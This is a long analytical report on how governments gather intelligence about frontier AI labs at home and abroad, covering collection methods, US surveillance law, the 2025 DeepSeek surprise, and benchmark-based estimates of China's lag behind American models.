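# What Governments Can Learn About Frontier AI Labs, at Home and Abroad

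## What governments need to know about AI labs and how they find out

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Governments now treat the abilities of these companies as a matter of national security. They use intelligence agencies to spy on the labs of rival countries, but they mostly have to ask their own labs for information. A foreign government may therefore know more about a country's labs than that country's own government does, a possibility that officials and researchers have only begun to take seriously.

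A lab makes a model in a training run, in which many specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the training of a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

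A lab's staff can use a new model before customers can buy it. After the training run ends, the lab still has to test the model, tune its behaviour and find enough chips to serve it to customers. A lab may hold a model back for longer because it costs too much to serve or because the lab thinks it too dangerous to sell. Labs never release some models, and instead use them to help train smaller, cheaper ones. So the best model a lab sells gives a lower bound on what the lab can do, and outsiders can't easily tell how far above that bound the lab is.

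### The questions

A government that wanted a full picture of a lab would need answers to roughly six questions.

1. **How capable is the best internal model?** An internal model is one that the lab has trained and may be using but has not released. This is the question that matters most for warning, since it bears on what the public, and other governments, will face some months later.
2. **How much compute does the lab have, and where?** Compute limits how large a training run the lab can attempt and how many copies of a model it can run.
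3. **What are its key methods?** Better methods get the same capability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. Two analysts who agree exactly on a lab's chip count could therefore disagree twentyfold, after a single year, about what those chips are worth.
4. **How much of the lab's research does AI do?** Models that can automate AI research could drive fast progress just by running, without another giant training run for anybody to notice.
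5. **How good is the lab's security?** If a thief can copy the weights, the lab's capability is also the thief's. Nobody can easily prove afterwards that every copy is gone.
6. **What does the lab plan to do?** This covers the next training run, the next release, and what the lab would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

### Ways of finding out

Intelligence agencies call the gathering of information "collection", whatever the method. No single method covers the whole list.

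| Way of finding out | What it can answer | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources (papers, job adverts, filings, news) | Staff, published methods, announced sites and plans | Internal models, and whatever the lab has stopped publishing |
| Human sources | Plans, methods, how staff use AI, weak points in security | The whole picture, since few employees see all of a lab |
| Signals and cyber collection | Most things that staff write down; at the extreme, the weights | Anything kept off the networks an agency can reach |
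| Imagery | Sites, building size, power and cooling, hence rough compute | Which chips are inside and what they are computing |
| Financial records | Chip purchases, rentals, spending on electricity | Smuggled chips; capability |
| Allied services | Any question on which the ally has collected | How good the ally's source is, and what the ally held back |
| Testing of released models | Capability of what is on sale, and the lag between countries | Internal models, plans, most methods |
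| Company disclosure | All six questions, if the company answers fully | What the company leaves out or has never measured |

Compute leaves the most physical traces. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, and buildings of that size are hard to hide from satellites. States have long monitored each other this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recounts that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorised "national technical means", a state's own remote monitoring tools such as satellites and signals interception, and forbade the parties to interfere with each other's. Intelligence agencies have also found undeclared nuclear sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 strike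 on a Syrian reactor, and predicts that agencies will hunt for secret data centres in a similar way.

The comparison with nuclear monitoring has limits. No treaty protects the monitoring of AI facilities, so a state that dislikes being watched may cover its facilities or disperse them. Data centres are also ordinary commercial buildings, and most of the thousands that exist are not used to train frontier models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for hidden data centres. They note that covert sites may be hard to detect and that, as techniques for distributed training improve, many small sites can act as one large one. The supply chain is narrow, but some chips are smuggled. These often come without formal records, as Barnett observes, and may then be invisible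 to financial intelligence.

Even with a perfect chip count, a government would know little about how the chips are used. Scher and Thiergart considered whether an outsider could tell a training run from other work by non-invasive signs such as power consumption, and judged this would be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it. Their more reliable options require access, for instance inspectors in the building, or a data centre trusted by both sides where a verifier can re-run part of the declared work. An outside government has neither. It can usefully estimate how large a training run a lab could do, but it has to guess what the lab is actually running.

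Capability is easier to measure, provided that a government can get access to the model. Anyone can test a commercial model by buying access, or an open-weight one by downloading it. To test an internal model, a government must either be invited by the lab or steal the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that governments might gain access to models for evaluation, "possibly via espionage". Either way, the model may not be the lab's best, and the tests may not be good. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages, so even a tester with full access could miss important properties.

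The answers to the remaining questions, about methods, automation of research, security and plans, are mostly in people's heads and messages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that agencies looking for covert projects start with the individuals and organisations likely to be involved, then use human and signals intelligence much as they did against covert weapons programmes. Barnett suggests that because so few researchers can advance the frontier, a government would struggle to recruit the top ones into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblowers and interviews highly, since people can speak to almost any kind of claim. But a source knows about only one team, and only up to when they last had access. The field moves fast enough that a six-month-old account of a lab's best model is out of date.

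Open-source intelligence, which draws on public material, should come before all of this because it is cheap and helps spies decide where to look. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, from the American think tank the Special Competitive Studies Project, repeats a long-standing estimate that more than 80 percent of the information needed for intelligence and policy is publicly or commercially available. That estimate is for intelligence in general and can't be assumed to hold for frontier labs. More usefully, the paper points out that the material disappears once the targets realise someone is reading it. They move pages, add access controls, edit or delete documents, or require every visitor to provide a local phone number and an official identity number.

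### The legal divide

Most of the methods above become unlawful, or at least much harder, when American agencies use them on an American company. Most of the restrictions come from two texts. Executive Order 12333, signed by Ronald Reagan in 1981, sets the general rules for US intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) puts certain kinds of surveillance under a special court. Both protect "United States persons", which can include companies. In the Department of Defense's *Executive Order 12333* text, the term includes any corporation incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The FISA definition, in GovInfo's *Title 50* of the US Code, is nearly the same. OpenAI is a United States person and DeepSeek is not, though an American citizen on DeepSeek's staff would be.

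The intelligence agencies can use most of their collection methods against a lab in Hangzhou. Under the executive order, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several others may collect foreign intelligence by clandestine means. The intelligence offices of the Treasury, Energy and State departments may collect only openly or from public sources, which matters because much of the government's economic and scientific expertise sits in those departments. Much of the clandestine work involves no court. According to a 2013 NSA factsheet quoted in The Intercept (2014), FISA "only regulates a subset" of the agency's signals intelligence, and the majority is conducted solely under the executive order.

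Section 702 of FISA is particularly useful for studying foreign labs. It lets agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of non-Americans whom they believe to be abroad, such as a Chinese engineer with an American email account. Congress let the authority lapse in June 2026, and a month later Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that Congress was showing no hurry to restore it. Collection continued anyway. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and that the law lets collection continue until the certification expires.

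US intelligence agencies face tighter limits when the lab is in San Francisco. The CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the United States, apart from training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. With narrow exceptions, only the FBI may search premises without consent. An agency that wanted its own person on the lab's staff would normally have to tell the lab's officials who that person worked for. For any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or the agent of one, and training a very capable model does not make a company either. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons, such as an American company's work on an unreleased model.

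US agencies still have several legal ways to learn about American labs. They may collect public information and anything a company agrees to give them, and that consent is the legal basis for voluntary testing agreements. They may investigate foreign spies who target a lab. They could also learn about a lab indirectly. If the NSA intercepted a Chinese report on an American lab's internal model, the report would reveal what a foreign power knew, and so could count as foreign intelligence. FISA's "minimization" rules limit how agencies may keep and share information about Americans obtained this way, but they allow officials to name a US person where the name is necessary to understand the intelligence. Congress can also pass a law requiring companies to report, a power that no government has over labs abroad.

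These limits exist for good reasons. Congress passed FISA after a Senate committee documented years of government spying on American activists and political figures, and the executive order aims for a "proper balance" between essential information and the protection of individual interests. An AI lab is an especially sensitive target because its servers hold a very large number of people's private conversations. The government is also the lab's regulator and often its customer, so an official with secret access to a company's plans would have obvious ways to abuse it. Foreign collection already picks up some Americans' messages, and the dispute over renewing Section 702 is largely about whether agents should need a warrant to search them. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that privacy advocates objected to two senior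 Democrats who were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sat.

Agencies can also be more cautious than the rules require. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the "DeepSeek Surprise"*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief prompted by the Chinese lab's unexpected success, complains that intelligence experts face "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they can contact their counterparts in American industry. It says the agencies treat these conversations as foreign intelligence collection, which subjects them to the same reviews. It calls the constraints outdated and partly self-imposed, and urges officials to loosen them. Since the order already permits collection by consent, the complaint seems fair about the paperwork. Analysts who never talk to people building frontier models will be worse at judging foreign ones. But making these conversations easier would not entitle anyone to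 see an internal model that a company wanted to keep private.

The US government has lately begun to share information more freely with AI labs. *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms* (The Express Tribune, 9 December 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the CIA had set up a unit to brief leading American technology companies on Chinese AI. This broke with a longstanding policy against passing on foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage. The Post could not establish which companies were taking part or how much information they were receiving. If the report is right, the CIA may now be giving American labs kinds of information about their Chinese rivals that it could not lawfully set out to collect about the American labs themselves.

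### Three kinds of gap

A government may not know something about a lab because someone is hiding it, because nobody has looked, or because the lab doesn't know it either. People tend to conflate these as "secrecy" and propose more spying as the solution to all three.

Finding hidden facts is a natural job for intelligence agencies. These facts include smuggled chips in an unmarked building or an internal model that a lab has not disclosed. Spies, inspectors and whistleblowers can uncover them abroad. At home, a law that requires labs to report can also reveal some of them. The number of hidden facts is hard to estimate, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how large the risk of secret AI projects is and what governments could do to detect them.

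Governments can find facts that nobody has looked for by ordinary means, such as giving analysts with the right languages time to read. The Cipher Brief article argues that American intelligence collection and analysis still focus mostly on traditional security threats and too little on foreign technology, and that public signs about DeepSeek were there for anyone who knew where to look. Governments can also miss facts about domestic labs because no official has the job of asking, even when a lab might readily answer. Outsiders can easily mistake this for concealment, and accusing a lab of hiding things is a poor way to seek an answer that a phone call could have provided.

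Governments also need some facts that the lab itself lacks. Its staff may not know everything their newest model can do, since their tests cover only what someone thought to test. They may have no good measure of how much AI speeds up their own research, and they may not know that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Barnett argues that the field as a whole understands AI development so poorly that governments may be unable to tell when it is too late to restrain it. Reading the lab's email would not reveal any of this, except perhaps the theft. The thief's own government might know about the theft first.

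A foreign government could most plausibly be better informed than the home government about hidden facts, because spies working abroad may use methods that the law denies to agencies at home. For facts that nobody has looked for, the better-informed government would be whichever one looks. For capabilities that a model's makers have not discovered, it would be the one that had the model and tested it well, whether the lab gave it access or it stole the weights.

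## DeepSeek in January 2025: a public company that surprised Washington

DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, released a general-purpose model, V3, in late December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, about a month later, in January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. R1's results were comparable to those of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced only the previous September. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of both its models and published papers on how it had made them.

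R1 was a fairly cheap addition to V3. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in an experiment called R1-Zero. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the team began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it had the model generate many answers and trained on the good ones. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful.

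In late January, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, and TechSpot reported that Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day. According to The Cipher Brief, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many of the leading American developers said they were surprised.

DeepSeek's progress in catching up with American labs alarmed Washington, and some commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. In testimony to Congress, the policy researcher Tim Fist called the comparison misleading, because DeepSeek's best work matched American models from mid-2024 and was about eight months behind the state of the art. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that DeepSeek still depended on American-designed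 hardware.

### What the published numbers show

Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. It assumed a rental price of $2 for each:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The size of the run in FLOP follows from two other published numbers. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (another name for a weight) for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" and activates only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

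6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An analyst can use the second result to check the first. A total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.788 million GPU-hours is about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia rates this class of chip at roughly 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for part of the work. Chips in large training runs commonly reach about a third of their 16-bit rating, so the claimed hours are plausible.

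A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also makes the claim look less mysterious. Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta's model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on a similar amount of text, about 11 times as many as V3. Llama activates all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times V3's 37 billion. The published design therefore accounts for nearly all of the saving, so explaining it doesn't require a secret method or a hidden stock of chips.

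But the $5.6 million covered only part of the cost of building DeepSeek's models. The company had warned that the figure included only the official training run and left out earlier research and trial experiments, a caveat that Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes in a correction. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. The best-known outside estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In its report *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million headline to quoting one part of a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole.

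| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Notional chip rental for V3's official training run |
| More than $500 million | Hardware spending over the company's history, a minimum according to Patel and colleagues |
| About $1.6 billion | All the company's servers, in the same estimate |
| $944 million | Running those servers, in the same estimate |

TechSpot presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs" behind the $5.6 million claim. This compares the cost of a fleet of servers, which a company can use for years and for many models, with the cost of a single training run on some of them.

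Outside estimates of DeepSeek's chips differed too. Some people credited it with 50,000 H100s, then among Nvidia's most powerful chips. Patel and colleagues also counted about 50,000, but they included every chip of the same generation, called Hopper. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and had H20s with many more on order. Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 to comply with American export rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, while the H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's raw speed. If the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole stock could do about as much arithmetic as 25,000 H100s, half of what the first estimate implied.

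DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which works out to about 57 days. This doesn't contradict the larger estimates of how many chips it had, since a lab rarely puts all its chips on one job, and DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. Barnett's range for training a frontier model starts at 10,000 chips, so an agency searching satellite images for sites of that size would have had no reason to notice this run.

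### What was public beforehand

The Cipher Brief article lists signs that American analysts could have found. Chinese media ran admiring profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, the year it was founded. They described its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as well as its premises in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district and a "massive" new office of 1,950 square metres. Hangzhou ran China's largest programme of "computing vouchers", which reimbursed model developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing a year.

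These signs are weaker than they look in hindsight. An office of 1,950 square metres is not large for a technology company, and plenty of Chinese start-ups said they were pursuing AGI. The vouchers would have led an analyst only to a city full of AI companies, and they were small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek had invested in chips with High-Flyer's money.

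The technical signs were better. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, a remarkable purchase for a hedge fund. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, with a new technique that cut the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93 percent. Patel and colleagues say this caught the attention of many leading American labs. DeepSeek boasted in job adverts of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months, and complained that the American public had not cared.

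DeepSeek's papers also listed its researchers by name. Using data collected in February 2025, the Hoover Institution found 223 authors credited on five of the papers and traced the careers of 211 through a public catalogue of research. An intelligence analyst could have started the same work in 2024 with the earlier papers.

The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), which carried a Bloomberg story, reports that US military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code onto their workstations in autumn 2024, months before the surprise. The department's security teams weren't worried because the connection to China wasn't clear to them. Employees used the chatbot later, in January, connecting to Chinese servers for at least two days before the Pentagon moved to block the site. The Cipher Brief also points to reports of chatbot use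 as early as autumn 2024, and infers that some national security staff already knew what it could do. The Star's account suggests instead that the department failed to identify the origin of software it already had.

### OpenAI's estimate of its own lead

The government did have one estimate of how far ahead the United States was, from OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, described it at a Washington conference in June 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later.

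The estimate was therefore right about the timing, but Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to replicate its reasoning breakthrough. Mulligan called the discovery jarring for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

Even the claim that DeepSeek came first is debatable. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, and that it scored higher than R1 on the benchmarks Google reported, though Google reported only three. R1 had caught up with o1, which was already on sale, but OpenAI had by then shown results for o3, a considerably stronger model. A lead of "four to six months" could mean the gap between two companies' products, between their internal models, or between one company's internal model and the other's product. Officials who did not ask which one OpenAI meant could have drawn quite different conclusions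 from the same number.

To estimate its lead, a lab has to know its own position and its rival's. OpenAI knew its own better than any official could, but had to judge DeepSeek from papers, products and industry gossip. American intelligence agencies could spy on DeepSeek but not on OpenAI. A good estimate would have combined OpenAI's knowledge of itself with any intelligence the agencies had on DeepSeek. It is not publicly known whether anyone in government tried this. Mulligan's account also has limits, since it comes from a company employee speaking months afterwards.

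OpenAI also had an interest in the answer. A company that wants government contracts and political support benefits from looking like the national champion, and perhaps benefits more if its lead looks narrow enough to need protecting. I see no evidence that OpenAI skewed its estimate, and the timing proved correct. But an official with no second source could not have known whether the estimate was honest or self-serving.

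### Collection or attention

Washington may have been surprised because its agencies had failed to obtain secrets about DeepSeek, or because too few people were reading what DeepSeek had published. There is good evidence of inattention. *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, published by From the New World, says its author never heard the company mentioned in Washington during 2024, and estimates that common knowledge in industry and academia takes about two years to get there. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly complained that many policymakers seemed completely off guard even though open sources had discussed DeepSeek's importance months before. These are impressions, but the timing supports them. V3's weights, its training hours and the $5.6 million figure were all online in December, a month before Washington and the stock market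 became alarmed.

However, R1 also surprised AI companies and equity analysts who closely follow technical publications, according to Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes*, which calls DeepSeek "an open secret to many". One of the article's explanations is that they had assumed the American lead was insurmountable. An analyst with the same assumption could have read every DeepSeek paper and still dismissed the company.

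By mid-2024, the public record was enough to justify a warning that DeepSeek was a serious lab with original ideas and a lot of chips, but not a prediction that it would match o1 by January. To predict that, an agency would have needed to see R1 while it was still an internal model, or read the messages of the people training it. Even excellent collection might have given only a few months' notice, because OpenAI had not announced o1 until September. Patel and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's speed to how new the method was. Reinforcement learning on top of an existing model was giving large gains for relatively little compute, so a capable follower could catch up quickly. An analyst who understood this could have warned, without any secret source, that someone would soon match o1.

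Inattention therefore seems the better explanation for most of the surprise, and a lack of secret collection the better explanation for the part about timing. This judgement rests only on public evidence. As the Cipher Brief article concedes, much of what the agencies know is classified, so outsiders cannot say how much the agencies knew about DeepSeek before the releases. The article infers from officials' surprise that the agencies had not given a proper warning, but the agencies might have written one that senior officials never read. In that case, neither more spies nor more readers of Chinese papers would have helped much.

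Once the papers were out, American officials could look up V3's parameter count, training data and GPU-hours, and run the weights themselves. OpenAI had published none of this for o1. Unless OpenAI had shared it privately, the US government had access to more of this information about a leading Chinese model than about a leading American one.

DeepSeek's openness didn't reassure everyone. In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told an audience to assume that China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). That is a sensible precaution for planners, but it doesn't help them estimate how much better any hidden models might be.

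### Proposed remedies and what the government did

The Cipher Brief article proposed a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would build on a small office under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The centre would analyse information from every kind of source, plan collection and work with private companies. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint long-range assessments, would regularly produce "net assessments" of important technologies. Because a net assessment compares the strengths of both sides, these would draw on the knowledge of American and allied companies. Officials would brief Congress and the public on them each year. The article also recommended that the CIA, the NSA and others devote more collection to foreign technology, and that more export control staff at the Commerce Department hold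 security clearances.

The Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology already existed when DeepSeek surprised Washington. Its first director's biography on the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes it as newly established to improve the intelligence agencies' understanding of new technologies and their supply chains. It was set up in 2024, so it had little time to show results before DeepSeek released V3.

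In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that intelligence agencies treat other countries' most advanced AI projects as a priority for collection, and share what they learn, wherever those projects could affect national security. They would work with the Energy Department, the National Security Council, the White House science office and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The recommendation is a single sentence in a section about encouraging AI adoption, and it names no lead agency, though many of the plan's other recommendations do.

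The plan also calls for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to conduct regular net assessments comparing how widely the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. That information is useful, but it doesn't show how good a foreign lab's next model will be. The Cipher Brief's version would have come closer to addressing that question.

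Guest welcomed the new task as critical for avoiding another surprise. Jenny Marron, a colleague at IAPS, was less sure the agencies could carry it out. She noted that the three executive orders released by then dealt only with promoting American AI, and that agencies had lost staff and money. Oscar Delaney, another colleague, observed that the plan provided for meaningful oversight of adversaries' AI but included relatively little on transparency from American developers. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking how the White House was coordinating the plan across agencies.

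ODNI was shrinking at the same time. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that its workforce had fallen from nearly 2,000 in February 2025 to about 1,500 by mid-August, with a target of about 1,300. ODNI cut the Strategic Futures Group, the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting arm, which it accused in its *Fact Sheet* of pushing a partisan agenda and neglecting its purpose. It also announced there that IARPA, the agencies' research funding body, would turn from long-term concepts to near-term problems. Whether or not the complaint about partisanship was fair, these changes left less capacity for the long-range work that the Cipher Brief article had recommended. In July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

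The technology office has fared better. ODNI now calls it a "top-tier mission priority" with an "elevated role", and it contains IARPA. It also leads the agencies' work on collecting and analysing intelligence about emerging technology, which is much of what the proposed centre was meant to do. But one of its groups covers AI together with biotechnology, quantum computing, sanctions, cryptocurrency, undersea cables and critical minerals. ODNI's *Leadership* page lists the duties of the office's director, Ricky Gill, as supporting investment security, advancing the administration's commercial policy and looking after the agencies' own technology needs, but does not include warning about foreign labs. MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform* describes a planned data platform for economic security work, which should first be used in 2027 or 2028.

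Jay Clayton, the new DNI, has at least shown interest in the subject. IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026) reports that he said at his July 2026 confirmation hearing that intelligence assessments must take more account of economic and technological competition. In October, President Trump also made him White House AI czar. According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Clayton therefore oversees intelligence on foreign labs and has direct contact with American ones. He could use both to gather the information that an estimate like OpenAI's requires, though the American companies can still decline to provide it.

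## Estimating China's lag by testing its models: the 2026 estimates and Kimi K3

Before R1, Washington's estimate of the American lead came from OpenAI. Officials can also measure the lead by testing Chinese models. In 2026 government bodies and outside researchers published many measurements of this kind, ranging from a few weeks to about nine months. Some of the widest disagreements were about a single model.

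### How to measure a lag

An analyst scores a Chinese model, finds the first American model to reach that score, and takes the difference between their release dates.

The research group Epoch AI publishes scores that make this easy to try. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, came out on 6 November 2025 and scores 145.1. The first American model to score at least that much was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, which went on sale on 16 April 2025:

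6 November 2025 − 16 April 2025 = 204 days ≈ 6.7 months

Moonshot was therefore nearly seven months behind OpenAI on this index. Another Chinese company, Alibaba, had reached a similar score in July, so China's best lab trailed OpenAI by less. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

The estimated lag depends on which date counts as a model's release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before selling it, and counting from the announcement would make Moonshot's lag ten and a half months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so that interval spans more than three months of progress.

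*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. But someone who wants to know how long the United States has to prepare for a Chinese equivalent of today's best American model needs the forward-looking gap.

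After a sudden advance, the lag in months can differ a lot from the time needed to close the gap in points. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, and eight points below them. At 14 points a year, closing eight points would take about seven months.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the job of assessing American and adversary AI systems and the state of competition between them. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier.

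DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
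| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Mathematics results alone would put V4 ahead of Opus 4.6, implying a lag of less than about two months, but PortBench results alone would put it well behind that model. V4 did particularly badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests with private questions. CAISI had kept PortBench's questions private and ARC-AGI-2's makers had kept most of theirs private, so labs couldn't easily train on them.

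To turn scores like these into a single level of ability, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimated the abilities of 35 models by fitting scores to their results on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five fields equally. On its scale, every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

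CAISI took sensible precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its setup. It also reported a result favorable to DeepSeek. V4 cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable.

CAISI is also supposed to promote American leadership in AI, so an independent check is useful. UK AISI, which is part of the British government, tested V4 only on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4 matched a model five months older on short tasks, but on a longer simulated attack it did worse than a model seven months older that had not itself been at the frontier. These results broadly support CAISI's, although they cover only one field. Epoch's estimate of four months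 for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with CAISI's eight, since Epoch uses a similar statistical method. The difference most likely comes from the choice of benchmarks, particularly CAISI's use of private ones.

### What the intelligence agencies said

The intelligence agencies' public statements were much less specific. The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (2026), an unclassified report to Congress published in March, has about a page on AI. It calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies credited China's progress in spreading AI at home and abroad to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher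 Brief. Neither outlet quotes an estimate of how far behind China was. The agencies may well have a classified one, and in the report's foreword they offer policymakers more information in private.

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies, jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Most of the statement is advice to businesses, such as to install security updates faster and replace old systems. It does not mention China or any AI lab.

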